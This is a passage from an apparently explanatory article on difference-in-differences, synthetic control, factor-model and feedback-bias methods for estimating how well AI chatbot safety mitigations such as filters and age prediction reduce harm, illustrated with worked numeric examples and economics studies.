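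If every unit eventually gets the mitigation, Callaway and Sant'Anna use the units that don't have it yet as the comparison group. This may be the better choice even when some units never get it. Arkhangelsky and Imbens worry that units that never adopt a treatment may be fundamentally different from the rest, and there may also be very few of them. A company's business accounts could be an example of both problems.

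Callaway and Sant'Anna assume parallel trends between each group and its controls. If necessary, this assumption can be limited to units with similar measured traits. They also assume the mitigation stays on once it starts. Age prediction probably meets this condition if the units are countries, but not if they are accounts.

The parallel-trends assumption remains the main weakness. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their estimator to US minimum wages and teenage employment from 2001 to 2007. It showed a modest loss of jobs, whereas a two-way regression with extra constants for each region and year showed none. But they also tested for parallel trends and found evidence against them, and they advise interpreting the result with care.

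Abraham and Sun's correction applies to the event study, a regression that replaces the single D_it with a separate indicator for each number of periods before or after the start. Analysts use the coefficients after the start to see how an effect develops, and those before the start to check for diverging trends. Abraham and Sun show that both sets of coefficients can be misleading when groups with different start dates respond differently. The coefficient for the second month can include effects from the first or third, and the coefficients before the start can include effects from after it. In 1,000 simulated panels with parallel trends and growing positive effects, the coefficient for the period just before the start was usually negative, which an analyst would have read as diverging trends.

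Their solution is to estimate a separate coefficient for each combination of start date and time since the start, and then average these coefficients across groups in proportion to group size. The controls are units that never get the treatment. If there are none, the control is the last group to start, and the analysis uses only the periods before that group starts. Abraham and Sun applied this method to survey data from 2,813 older Americans who had been in hospital. The ordinary event study suggested that a hospital stay lowered patients' own medical spending and raised their earnings, though neither result was statistically significant. The new method gave the more believable estimates that spending rose and earnings fell.

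Borusyak and colleagues estimate the missing harm rates directly, in a method they call imputation:

1. Fit the unit and period constants using only the cells without the mitigation.
2. Add the two constants to predict what each treated cell's harm rate would have been without it.
3. Subtract this prediction from the recorded rate, and average the differences with whatever weights suit the question.

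In the example, the untreated months of B and C show a general fall of 2 by month 2, and C's show a fall of 3 by month 3. The predicted values without treatment are therefore 38 and 37 for A in months 2 and 3, and 27 for B in month 3. Subtracting these from the observed values again gives effects of −4, −10 and −4.

On noisy real data, the three methods give different answers, partly because imputation uses all the earlier periods. In the rebate data, confidence intervals were about 50% longer than imputation's with an estimator that uses households still waiting for their rebates as controls, and 2 to 3.5 times as long with Abraham and Sun's. Borusyak and colleagues prove that imputation is the most precise unbiased method of its kind when shocks are equally variable and unrelated over time. A long misuse campaign would violate these conditions, but imputation generally remained more precise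 in their simulations of such violations. However, imputation requires a stronger assumption about trends before the launch. If two regions were drifting apart a year before the launch and then stopped, the old drift would affect the imputation estimate but not an estimate that uses the last month before launch as its baseline.

| Method | Where the estimate of harm without the mitigation comes from | What it still assumes |
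|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Change since the last period before launch, in units that never get the mitigation or don't have it yet | Parallel trends from that period on; the mitigation stays on; no effect before launch |
| Abraham and Sun | Change in units that never get it, or in the last group before it starts | Parallel trends across all groups; the mitigation stays on; no effect before launch |
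| Borusyak and colleagues | Unit and period constants fitted to every cell without the mitigation | Parallel trends for every unit in every period; no effect before launch |

None of these methods can estimate A's effect of −10 from the table with only regions A and B, because every region has the filter in month 3. They can estimate only the −4 in month 2. An ordinary event study with coefficients only for the months after launch would give the −10, but only by assuming that the filter's first-month effect was the same in B as in A. That assumption happens to be true in this example, but no data in the table support it. A company that wants to know the long-run effect of a mitigation therefore needs to leave some units without it for a long time.

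### Whether negative weights matter much

Arkhangelsky and Imbens think that concerns about negative weights have "perhaps been exaggerated", partly because the problem need not arise if start dates are unrelated to the size of the effects, as in a randomised experiment. That argument applies when a filter works better in some regions than in others, but not when its effect grows with time since launch. In the example, the regression would have given −1 even if a coin toss had decided whether A or B went first.

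They also point out that researchers often accept negative weights elsewhere, including in ordinary linear regression, when avoiding them would mean relying more on another doubtful assumption. They find it somewhat inconsistent to allow any pattern of effects while insisting on a simple additive model for harm without the mitigation. Another, practical objection is that companies usually want to predict what a mitigation will do in places that don't have it yet, and a method that puts no structure on the effects gives no basis for prediction. Borusyak and colleagues agree on this point, and their framework lets an analyst impose such structure openly.

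These are good reasons not to treat the repairs as a complete solution, but they do little to justify keeping the old regression, which Arkhangelsky and Imbens themselves advise against using routinely. The weights depend only on which units had the mitigation when, so an analyst can calculate them before looking at any harm data. If none is negative and effects seem stable, the choice of method may make little difference. Arkhangelsky and Imbens recommend examining the simple comparisons directly to see whether they vary with the start date, the time since launch or the length of the gap between the periods compared. In the two-region example, an analyst who did this would find one comparison of −4 and another of +2, and would know that something was wrong with the average.

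### A staggered design with AI coding tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used imputation to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers matched 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor at various dates between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They counted a project as adopting Cursor when a Cursor configuration file first appeared in its public history.

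In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The average gain over the whole period was only 29%, and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not clearly rise. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases persisted. The average for lines of code is a poor summary of a large effect that vanished, and a two-way regression could have distorted it further. Safety teams could see the same pattern if users take a few weeks to learn how to bypass a new filter.

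He and colleagues don't know which version of Cursor or which language model each project used. Cursor's agent features came out in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025, so projects adopted different products under the same name. The results barely changed when they separately analyzed projects that adopted Cursor before and after these dates. They argue that the study measures the effect of adopting Cursor as people use it in practice, across all versions and models. That is a reasonable measure for a team deciding whether to adopt the tool, but Cursor's developers can't use it to learn which component caused the extra warnings.

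### Releases that bundle several changes

AI companies often face this problem because they may release a new filter with a new model version. Analysts commonly respond by giving each change its own variable in the regression. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) reports that 18% of the two-way fixed effects papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2012 had more than one treatment variable. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille prove that in such regressions, one treatment's coefficient can include part of another's effect.

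Suppose a company has four regions and makes its changes between two months. Region 1 gets nothing, region 2 the filter, region 3 the new model, and region 4 both. The filter's effect is −4 wherever it is on. The new model's effect is −3 in region 3 but −9 in region 4, perhaps because the old model handled region 4's language badly. The regression's coefficient for the filter is the average of two comparisons:

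region 2 against region 1: −4

region 4 against region 3: (−4 − 9) − (−3) = −10

coefficient for the filter: ½·(−4) + ½·(−10) = −7

The filter's coefficient includes 3 points of harm reduction that came from the model. If the model had worked equally well in both regions, its effect would have cancelled and the coefficient would have been −4. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that, in general, the coefficient on one of two treatments is a weighted sum of that treatment's effects, with weights that add up to one, plus a weighted sum of the other treatment's effects, with weights that add up to zero. Weights in either sum can be negative. With three or more changes that overlap and influence one another, the coefficient can be wrong even if every effect is constant.

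This contamination can occur even when no region ever has both changes. Suppose one region gets only the filter, in month 3, and another gets only the new model, in month 2. The filter's coefficient is then the first region's change between months 2 and 3 minus the second region's change. If the filter's effect is −4 and the model's effect grows from −3 in month 2 to −9 in month 3, the coefficient is −4 − (−6) = +2, as in the comparison of B with A.

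In the four-region example, adding a variable that marks when a region has both changes brings the filter's coefficient back to −4. With more periods, adding such a variable can make the contamination worse, as it did when de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalyzed a study of US daycare regulations. Leaving the second treatment out of the regression also causes bias, but sometimes less than including it does. In the daycare data, the largest possible bias was almost five times greater with both regulations in the regression than with only one.

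Their stricter alternative compares units whose filter status changes from one month to the next, while everything else stays the same, with units that had the same combination of changes in place in the earlier month and kept it. It extends their earlier estimator for a single treatment. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that, for rollouts that stay on, the earlier estimator is identical to Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate of the immediate effect with not-yet-treated controls. The stricter version protects against contamination, but few units may qualify. In the daycare study, only a few of the states that changed a regulation had a valid match.

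If the filter and the new model arrive together in every region, no method can use these data to separate their effects. The regression variables for the two changes are identical, so statistical software will typically drop one and assign the joint effect to the other. The company can still estimate the combined effect of the release. To estimate the filter's effect alone, it would have to ship the two changes on different dates in at least some regions.

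OpenAI might be able to estimate the separate effect of ChatGPT's age prediction from its logs, because age prediction ran outside the EU for about seven months before ChatGPT for Teens. EU accounts could serve as the control for as long as they lacked age prediction. If they first got it as part of ChatGPT for Teens, their logs can show only the joint effect of the two.

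## The case for modelling diverging trends

The estimators for staggered rollouts still rely on parallel trends, and Arkhangelsky and Imbens call this kind of additivity "unrealistically strong". They argue that units differ partly because of other, unrecorded treatments. For a chatbot, these might include an earlier safety update or a new feature. If a filter's effect can differ between regions, the effects of those changes presumably can too. But when we use the same constant f_t for every region in a period, we assume that each change altered harm by the same amount in all of them.

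Lasting traits of each segment's users are a likely reason for diverging trends. Free accounts probably attract more people who like to try jailbreaks than business accounts do. When a new jailbreak spreads, harm then rises more among free accounts, and subtracting a constant from each segment doesn't remove that difference.

### Unequal reactions to common events

Economists model this by adding one term to harm without the mitigation:

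Y_it(0) = a_i + f_t + l_i·F_t + u_it

F_t is the size of some common event in period t, such as the number of attempts to misuse the chatbot, and l_i is how strongly unit *i* reacts to it. The analyst doesn't need to observe either. F_t is called a factor and l_i a loading. The whole equation is called a factor model, and it can contain several such terms. If every unit has the same l_i, the new term becomes part of f_t and trends are parallel again.

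If the loadings differ, difference-in-differences is biased. Write l_A and l_B for the average loadings of the units with and without the mitigation. Without it, the two groups' changes would have differed by

bias = (l_A − l_B)·(F_2 − F_1)

Suppose misuse attempts rise by 2 in the month when a company turns on a filter for consumers, and each unit of that rise adds 3 to the consumer rate and 1 to the business rate. Without the filter, the consumer rate would have risen from 46 to 52. The filter reduces it by 4, to 48, while the business rate rises from 12 to 14. Difference-in-differences gives (48 − 46) − (14 − 12) = 0, so the company wrongly concludes that the filter has no effect. The bias is (3 − 1)·2 = +4. If attempts had fallen by 2, the bias would have been −4 and the estimate −8, twice the filter's true effect.

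The bias disappears if the two groups react equally strongly to the event, or if the event is equally large before and after the mitigation. An analyst can therefore estimate the reactions, look for a comparison group that reacts like the treated one, or look for earlier months that resemble the later ones.

### Estimating the reactions

Bai (2009), in *Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, estimates the factors and loadings together with the effect b. With the unit and period constants written out, the analyst chooses all the unknowns to minimise

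Σ (Y_it − a_i − f_t − b·D_it − l_i·F_t)²

A computer can do this by starting from a guess at b and repeating two steps until the estimate stops changing. It first subtracts b·D_it and uses principal components to find the pattern l_i·F_t that explains most of what remains. It then holds that pattern fixed and estimates b again by ordinary regression. The method allows the mitigation to be related to the loadings, so a company can roll it out first to the segments that react most strongly. Bai proves that the estimate converges to the true b as both the number of units and the number of periods grow.

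However, *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) points out that this proof assumes the analyst knows the true number of factors. The number matters a great deal in a rollout with a single start date, because D_it is then a trait of the unit (1 if treated) multiplied by a trait of the period (1 after launch), which is the form of l_i·F_t. If the analyst allows one factor too many, the regression can assign the filter's entire effect to the extra factor, and the data no longer determine b. Arkhangelsky and Imbens describe a version by Yiqing Xu that models only harm without the mitigation and then fills in the missing values, much like imputation with factors added.

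The factor model may also be wrong. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (Juodis and Weidner, 2026) proves that Bai's estimate still converges to an average of the individual effects with no negative weights, without assuming parallel trends. The result requires a long panel and more factors as the panel grows, and valid confidence intervals generally require further assumptions. The weights are largest where the unit and period are least useful for predicting who had the mitigation. The result could suit account-level data on ChatGPT's age prediction, where classifications change back and forth. It doesn't apply if region and date fully determine who has a filter, because no unpredictable variation is left.

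### Synthetic control

With synthetic control, the analyst doesn't estimate the reactions at all. Instead, they build a comparison unit as a weighted average of untreated units, chosen to resemble the treated unit before the mitigation. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, writes the choice of weights as a minimisation problem. For treated unit A and untreated units *j*, choose the weights w_j that minimise

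Σ_h v_h·(X_hA − Σ_j w_j·X_hj)²

with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

Here X_hA is the value of the h-th predictor for the treated unit. Earlier harm rates can serve as predictors. The constants v_h set how much each predictor counts. One way to choose them is to split the months before launch in two, calculate weights from the first half for each candidate set of constants, and keep the set whose weights best predict the treated unit's harm rate in the second half. The estimated effect in a later month is the treated unit's harm rate minus the weighted average for that month.

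If misuse attempts rose and fell many times before the launch and the weighted average followed the treated unit throughout, the two probably react about equally strongly to common factors. A match over two or three months could easily be luck. Abadie adds that common factors must make the units move together substantially, because otherwise the units' past can't be used as a guide.

The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the method doesn't extrapolate beyond the untreated units. Most weights are usually zero, which makes the comparison easy to inspect. In a study of German reunification that Arkhangelsky and Imbens cite, the synthetic West Germany drew on only five of sixteen countries: Austria, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States.

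The ban on extrapolation becomes a problem when the treated unit is extreme. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* lists as a condition that some combination of the untreated units can reproduce the treated unit's values. The earlier example fails it, even with one more month of data and a third segment that reacts with strength 4:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
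| Segment A, consumers (filter from month 3) | 40 | 46 | 48 |
| Segment B, businesses (no filter) | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Segment C, users of a partner's app (no filter) | 31 | 39 | 47 |

Segment A has the highest rate in both earlier months, so no weighted average of B and C can match it. The closest match puts all the weight on C, which gives an estimated effect of 48 − 47 = +1, even though the filter actually reduced harm by 4. A company that deploys a filter in its worst segment first is likely to have this problem.

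### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine this weighting with unit constants. The comparison group then only has to move in parallel with the treated units, at whatever distance. With T_pre periods before the launch, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose unit weights w_j, again non-negative and adding up to one, and a constant w_0 to minimise Σ_t (w_0 + Σ_j w_j·Y_jt − Y_At)² + ζ²·T_pre·Σ_j w_j² over the periods before the launch. Y_At is the treated units' average.
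2. Choose weights λ_t for those earlier periods, under the same restrictions, and a constant λ_0 to minimise Σ_j (λ_0 + Σ_t λ_t·Y_jt − Y_j,after)² over the untreated units. Y_j,after is unit *j*'s average after the launch.
3. Run the two-way fixed effects regression, weighting each cell by the product of its unit and period weights.

The penalty ζ reduces the estimate's reliance on a few units. Arkhangelsky and colleagues set it to the size of a typical one-period change among untreated units.

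Without the penalty, the unit weights in the example are 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. Their weighted average is 24, 30 and 36 in the three months. Segment A is 16 above this average in months 1 and 2 and 12 above it in month 3, so the estimated effect is 12 − 16 = −4, which is correct.

With one factor, the remaining bias is

(l_A − Σ_j w_j·l_j)·(F_after − Σ_t λ_t·F_t)

Only one of the brackets needs to be zero, and here the first one is, because 1/3·1 + 2/3·4 = 3. If attempts had been as frequent in an earlier month as in month 3, an analyst could have compared month 3 with that month alone, and even business accounts would have been a good control.

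The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. California raised its cigarette tax in 1989, and Arkhangelsky and colleagues compared its cigarette sales with those of 38 other states from 1970 to 2000. Their November 2020 draft estimates that the tax reduced yearly sales per person by 27.4 packs with difference-in-differences (standard error 16.4), 19.8 with synthetic control (7.7) and 13.4 with the combined method (7.6). Sales in California had clearly not moved in parallel with the average of the other states, so the difference-in-differences estimate is the least believable. But the smallest estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, and we can't tell from the data which method came closest to the true effect.

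Simulations give a cleaner test because the true effect is known. Arkhangelsky and colleagues fitted factor models to real data, simulated 500 panels for each setting with a true effect of zero, and measured the typical error (the root mean square) of each method:

| Simulated data | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in US states, treatment related to minimum-wage laws | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
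| Wages, with equal reactions in all states | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| GDP of 111 countries, treatment related to democracy | 0.207 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| GDP, treatment assigned at random | 0.127 | 0.061 | 0.040 |

The extra flexibility barely reduces accuracy when all states react equally, and improves it considerably when they don't, even with random assignment, where it removes noise rather than bias. For hours worked, however, plain difference-in-differences had slightly less bias. All the simulated data also came from factor models, which generate the kind of data the method is designed for.

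Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, applied both methods to the release of ChatGPT. Using monthly data from January 2010 to August 2025, they compared US occupations that have many tasks people bring to the chatbot Claude (the exposed occupations) to those that have few. Plain difference-in-differences suggested that ChatGPT had raised unemployment in the exposed occupations by 1.2 percentage points, but the two groups had clearly been diverging before its release. This was probably because recessions hit the less exposed occupations harder, so their unemployment also fell further in the recoveries. The synthetic version found a negligible change in unemployment. For weekly earnings, where earlier trends were closer to parallel, the two methods gave similar estimates of $95 and $89.

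The mathematical guarantees for synthetic difference-in-differences require many periods before the mitigation and many untreated units that can be combined to resemble the treated ones. Shocks to a unit must not persist too long, or the analyst could mistake a temporary disturbance for a lasting pattern. The factor loadings must also stay stable, especially in the months after launch.

### Short panels and proxies

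A company may have only a few months of logs but thousands of business customers. Imbens, Kallus and Mao (2021), in *Controlling for Unmeasured Confounding in Panel Data Using Minimal Bridge Functions*, developed a method for panels of this shape. It uses a bridge function, a formula that turns a customer's earlier harm rates into the later rate expected without the mitigation. If the general trend affects all customers equally, the formula can be any weighted sum of the earlier monthly rates, with weights that add up to one, plus a constant for the trend. Difference-in-differences is the simplest case.

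With unequal reactions, the weights must also reproduce the later size of the common event. In the example, attempts stand at 0, 2 and 4 in the three months, so the weights on months 1 and 2 have to be −1 and 2:

−1 + 2 = 1

(−1)·0 + 2·2 = 4

A in month 3 without the filter: −40 + 2·46 = 52

The same formula correctly gives 14 for B and 47 for C, so the analyst can learn it from those two even though neither resembles A.

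On real data, regressing untreated units' later harm on their earlier harm gives biased weights, because earlier harm rates are noisy measures of the underlying traits. Adding more units doesn't remove this bias. Imbens and colleagues avoid it by also using untreated units' harm in still later months, which reflects the same traits but different shocks. This works only if shocks are independent from month to month, which would not hold during a misuse campaign lasting half a year. There must also be enough months, both before and after, to account for every unobserved trait that matters. If several formulas qualify, the method uses the one with the smallest coefficients.

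A proxy, a variable that reacts to the same hidden influence as the outcome but not to the treatment, can sometimes replace a long history of pre-launch data. Arkhangelsky and Imbens describe a method that rescales the proxy and subtracts it from the outcome. For a filter against sexual images, the proxy might be attempted misuse of a kind the filter doesn't cover. If this misuse rose by 3 before the launch while segment A's harm rose by 6, a further rise of 3 after the launch predicts another rise of 6 in harm, which again gives 52. The method fails if users whom the filter blocks turn to the other kind of misuse.

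Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, use two proxies. They start from a randomised trial whose control group later gets the treatment too, as when a company tests a filter on some users for a month and then turns it on for everyone. To estimate how the control group would have continued without it, they use the trend in an outside group that stayed untreated. They assume parallel trends only between people with the same traits, both observed (X) and hidden. In the outside group, the analyst looks for a function *d* that satisfies

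E[later outcome − earlier outcome − d(W, X) | Z, X] = 0

and then uses d(W, X) to predict the change in the control group. Given the traits, the proxy Z must be unrelated to the change in the outcome, and the proxy W must be unrelated both to Z and to which group a person is in. Both proxies must also vary enough with the hidden traits to stand in for them, and the two groups must overlap in those traits.

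For online platforms, Park and colleagues suggest that W could be earlier use of unrelated features, and Z could be network latency or the timing of a promotional banner. Latency seems risky for harm data, because a slow connection could affect whether people retry a refused prompt. The evidence so far comes from simulations, including one built on data from an Alzheimer's trial, not from platform logs.

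### Overfitting, short logs and new models

Arkhangelsky and Imbens recommend these richer models and weighting methods over routine two-way regressions when the panel has at least a modest number of units and periods. They don't favour any one of these alternatives, and they concede that a small panel may contain too little information for them to improve on the simpler method. Five regions and six months of logs would be a small panel.

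With so little data, the weights can fit noise. Suppose chance events raise segment A's rate in month 2 from 46 to 48. The difference-in-differences estimate against B falls by 2, from 0 to −2. The synthetic version, without its penalty, now puts all the weight on C, because C also rose by 8 between months 1 and 2. Its estimate falls by 4, from −4 to (48 − 48) − (47 − 39) = −8. The penalty limits these changes, but it also pulls the weights toward equality, which restores some of the original bias.

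Daily data would give a company more periods, but not necessarily more information about the reactions. A company can learn little about how each segment responds to a new jailbreak from thirty days without one. The California study had 19 years of data from before the tax, whereas OpenAI updated or replaced the default model for free ChatGPT users three times between late May and August 2026. Each new model may change which users can get harmful answers and how easily.

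A change of model can break the pattern that the weights depend on. In the example, suppose an update in month 3 closes a loophole that mainly consumers used, so that segment A's reaction falls from 3 to 2. Its harm rate without the filter would then be 40 + 2·4 = 48, which is the recorded figure. The filter therefore had no effect, but synthetic difference-in-differences still gives an estimate of −4. Common factor and synthetic control methods also do not use the order of the earlier months, as Arkhangelsky and Imbens observe, so data from a retired model can count as much as last month's, but dropping the old data makes overfitting more likely.

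A good match before the launch also doesn't protect against a shock that arrives with the mitigation. Indonesia's government blocked Grok four days before X introduced its geoblock. In weekly data, a synthetic Indonesia could match every earlier week perfectly, and the analyst would still credit the geoblock with the effect of the government's block. Arkhangelsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes there are no such shocks, that the data offer no clear test of this assumption, and that an analyst may have to argue for it from the history of the case. For a safety mitigation, that history includes why the company acted when it did, since a sudden rise in harm may have prompted the launch.

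## The case for modelling how the rollout was decided

A company usually knows why it turned on a filter in Brazil in March and left Canada for later, but none of the methods so far uses that knowledge directly. Some econometricians would start with it, because the reason for the order affects how well we can compare each unit with its own past. If Brazil went first because of a law that has been in force for years, the comparison may be fine. But if it went first because it had just had its worst month on record, harm would probably have fallen there anyway, and difference-in-differences would count that fall as an effect of the filter.

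Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which reasons are safe. Let ω_i stand for everything about unit *i* that influenced the decision, apart from pure chance. They prove that parallel trends holds for every decision rule that uses ω_i if and only if

E[Y_i2(0) − Y_i1(0) | ω_i] = E[Y_i2(0) − Y_i1(0)]

The reasons for the rollout decision must not help to predict how harm would have changed without the mitigation, though they can be closely related to how much harm there is.

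When this condition fails, parallel trends can still hold under a particular rule if two errors happen to cancel. Ghanem and colleagues don't think analysts should rely on that. Analysts rarely know the exact rule, especially when several people with different aims took part in the decision, but they can often find out what information those people had.

### Legal regimes, bad months and forecasts

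In the usual model, harm without the mitigation is a_i + f_t + u_it, and the condition becomes a statement about the shocks u_it.

A company that follows each region's legal regime is deciding on lasting traits. If a_i stands for all of these traits, parallel trends requires

E[u_i2 | a_i] = E[u_i1 | a_i]

Regions with the same lasting traits must have the same average shock before and after the launch. Economists developed fixed effects for this situation. The condition still fails if a trait changes how harm develops, for example, when free accounts react more strongly than business accounts to a new jailbreak.

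A company that reacts to a bad month is also using u_i1, which makes the requirement much stricter:

E[u_i2 | a_i, u_i1] = u_i1

Under this condition, if a misuse campaign has raised harm in a region by 8, the region's expected shock next month must also be 8. Some shocks persist, for example when a large new group of users arrives and stays. But most campaigns and fashions fade, and any fading violates the condition.

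Forecasts of trouble cause a different problem. Suppose a company turns on an image filter in a country shortly before an election because it expects a wave of faked pictures. The decision now depends on u_i2, a shock that hasn't happened yet. The wave arrives, harm rises despite the filter, and difference-in-differences suggests that the filter did nothing or made things worse. For an analyst who wants to allow for every possible reason, including accurate forecasts, parallel trends requires

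Y_i2(0) − Y_i1(0) = E[Y_i2(0) − Y_i1(0)]

for every single unit. Without the mitigation, harm would have to change by exactly the same amount everywhere, and not just on average. An analyst can check this in the comparison group, and almost any real log will fail, because regions without a filter don't all change by the same amount. Ghanem and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result. Anyone who applies difference-in-differences to real data is assuming something about how the company decided, even if they never mention it.

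Companies may also start where they expect a mitigation to help most. Parallel trends then holds only if the expected benefit is unrelated to how harm would have changed without the mitigation. A filter that blocks a fixed share of harmful requests prevents more harm where harm is about to rise, so a company that foresees the rise and starts there violates the assumption. The assumption is more plausible if the expected benefit depends on something lasting, such as how well the filter handles the local language.

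### How feedback biases the estimate

Feedback, the influence of a unit's past harm on whether and when it gets the mitigation, is probably common in safety work, since companies introduce mitigations in response to harm. Bonhomme (2026), in *Back to Feedback*, argues that economists have paid too little attention to it. The standard justification for fixed effects assumes strict exogeneity:

E[u_it | D_i1, …, D_iT] = 0 in every period *t*

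The weaker assumption of sequential exogeneity stops the list at the current period:

E[u_it | D_i1, …, D_it] = 0 in every period *t*

Strict exogeneity requires Brazil's getting the filter in March to be unrelated to its shock in February. Sequential exogeneity allows the February shock to have influenced the decision to add the filter in March. It still requires the March filter to be unrelated to the March shock, so, like strict exogeneity, it rules out scheduling the filter based on an accurate forecast of that shock.

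With two periods, the bias takes a few lines to derive. The constants a_i and f_t cancel as before. With E_A and E_B again as the averages for units with and without the mitigation, this leaves

E_A[Y_2 − Y_1] − E_B[Y_2 − Y_1]

= average effect on the treated + (E_A[u_2] − E_B[u_2]) − (E_A[u_1] − E_B[u_1])

= average effect on the treated − (E_A[u_1] − E_B[u_1])

Sequential exogeneity makes the u_2 bracket zero, but not the u_1 bracket. If u_1, the error before the launch, was higher on average in the treated group than in the other group, the estimate is too low by that difference, and the mitigation looks more effective than it is.

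In an invented case, a company runs a chatbot in many regions, all of which normally have 20 harmful events per 100,000 conversations. Rates vary by chance, and a bad month doesn't make the next one worse. After two months, the company turns on a filter in the few regions with the highest average rates. Together, these regions averaged 28 in each of the two months. The filter actually lowers the rate by 3 events per 100,000 conversations.

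| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen regions (filter from month 3) | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Other regions (no filter) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without the filter, the chosen regions would have returned to 20, so the filter accounts only for the fall from 20 to 17. Difference-in-differences gives

(17 − 28) − (20 − 20) = −11

The earlier shocks were 8 in the chosen regions and 0 in the others, so the bias is −(8 − 0) = −8. (Strictly, the other regions would average slightly less than 20 in the first two months, because the company had picked out the worst ones.)

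The problem doesn't show up in the earlier trends, since neither group changed between months 1 and 2. The company gave both months equal weight, so the regions it chose had equally bad luck in both. Bonhomme points out that a check of earlier trends can detect only a relation between the decision and the change in the shocks, while the bias depends on the level of the shocks just before the launch. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods*, find the same pattern in a model where outcomes carry over from one period to the next. If the decision rule treats the earlier periods alike, trends can be equal before the launch and still diverge after it.

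A longer log would help. With four months of earlier data, at 20, 20, 28 and 28, the rise would be visible. The two-way fixed effects regression would also compare month 3 of the table with an earlier average of 24, which gives −7 and halves the bias to −4. With eight earlier months, the average is 22 and the bias is −2. As a general approximation, according to Bonhomme, the bias of fixed effects halves when the number of periods doubles. First differences still give −11 however long the log is, because they compare the launch month with the month just before it. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator uses the same baseline and has the same problem.

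The bias can also hide a real effect. A cautious company might try out a filter in regions that have been unusually calm. Suppose those regions were at 12 by chance and would have returned to 20 without the filter, but rise only to 17 with it. Difference-in-differences gives 17 − 12 = +5, although the true effect is 17 − 20 = −3.

Feedback can also affect how long a mitigation stays on. Suppose a company tries a filter everywhere and keeps it only in regions where harm fell, which in some of them happened by chance that month. Marx and colleagues model units that learn from their own results in this way, and find that the parallel trends assumption holds only if each period's shock carries over in full to the next.

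### A job-training programme with a known answer

Job training is a good test of how large this bias can be, because economists can compare the method's estimates with those from a randomised experiment. People often enter training after their earnings have dipped, and some would have seen them recover without it. Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed data from the NSW programme, a US training scheme from the 1970s. They compared the change in earnings between 1975 and 1978 for 185 people in the experiment's treatment group with the change for 15,992 people outside the experiment.

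| | Estimated gain in yearly earnings, in dollars | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | 1,794 | 671 |
| Difference-in-differences | 3,621 | 610 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age, schooling and other traits | 2,436 | 653 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is twice the experimental one, and the adjustment removes about two thirds of that error. Earlier trends, checked using 1974 and 1975, differed by only 198 dollars (standard error 280), or 335 dollars (309) with the adjustment. An analyst without the experiment would therefore have had little reason to doubt the unadjusted estimate.

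To explain the error, Ghanem and colleagues use a model in which a fraction ρ of each unit's distance from the average carries over to the next period. The bias is then

(ρ − 1)·(earlier gap between the groups) + difference in later shocks

In the invented case, ρ is 0, the gap is 8 and the later shocks are equal, which again gives −8. In 1975, the future trainees earned 12,119 dollars less than the comparison group. Two estimates of ρ are 0.603 and 0.695, so the first term alone predicts a bias of 3,696 to 4,811 dollars. If people also selected themselves on later shocks as strongly as on earlier ones, the predicted bias falls to between 1,647 and 2,762 dollars. The actual error was 1,827 dollars. The formula predicts the right direction in each case, but the size it predicts depends heavily on an assumption about later shocks that nobody can check.

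The formula also shows that the main advantage of fixed effects, that the initial gap between the groups doesn't matter, holds only if ρ is exactly 1. Otherwise, the bias is proportional to the gap. In the two-segment example, free accounts started 30 above business accounts. If a tenth of that gap would have closed without the filter, the bias is −3, a quarter of the estimated −12. Analysts therefore have a good reason to choose comparison units with similar harm rates, even if they plan to subtract the difference anyway. But the formula assumes that the whole gap fades at one rate, so it fits poorly if the groups differ partly for lasting reasons and partly because of a bad month.

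### Decisions about whole regions

It might seem that decisions about whole regions avoid feedback. No company installs a filter for all of Brazil because one user had a bad day. Bonhomme accepts this, but splits the shock to user *i* in region *j* into two parts:

u_it = c·V_jt + e_it

V_jt is a shock to everyone in the region, e_it is a shock to the individual user, and the constant *c* sets how much the shared shock matters. The e_it cancel out when averaged over many users, but V_jt remains. Companies look at this regional average when they decide where to act. The wave of abuse on X that preceded the Grok restrictions was a shared shock. Treating each user as a separate unit doesn't help, because all users in a region share the shock that led to the decision.

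Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, provides a real example from government. Many states expanded it in 2014, and governors named the health of their residents among their reasons. Ghanem and colleagues compared deaths per 100,000 people aged 20 to 64 in these states with deaths in states that had not expanded it by 2019. Difference-in-differences suggests that the expansion reduced the rate by 2.6 (standard error 1.5). But in 2013 the rate was already 53.7 lower in the expanding states. If only 5% of that gap would have closed within a year without the expansion, the bias is 0.05 × 53.7 = 2.7, as large as the estimate.

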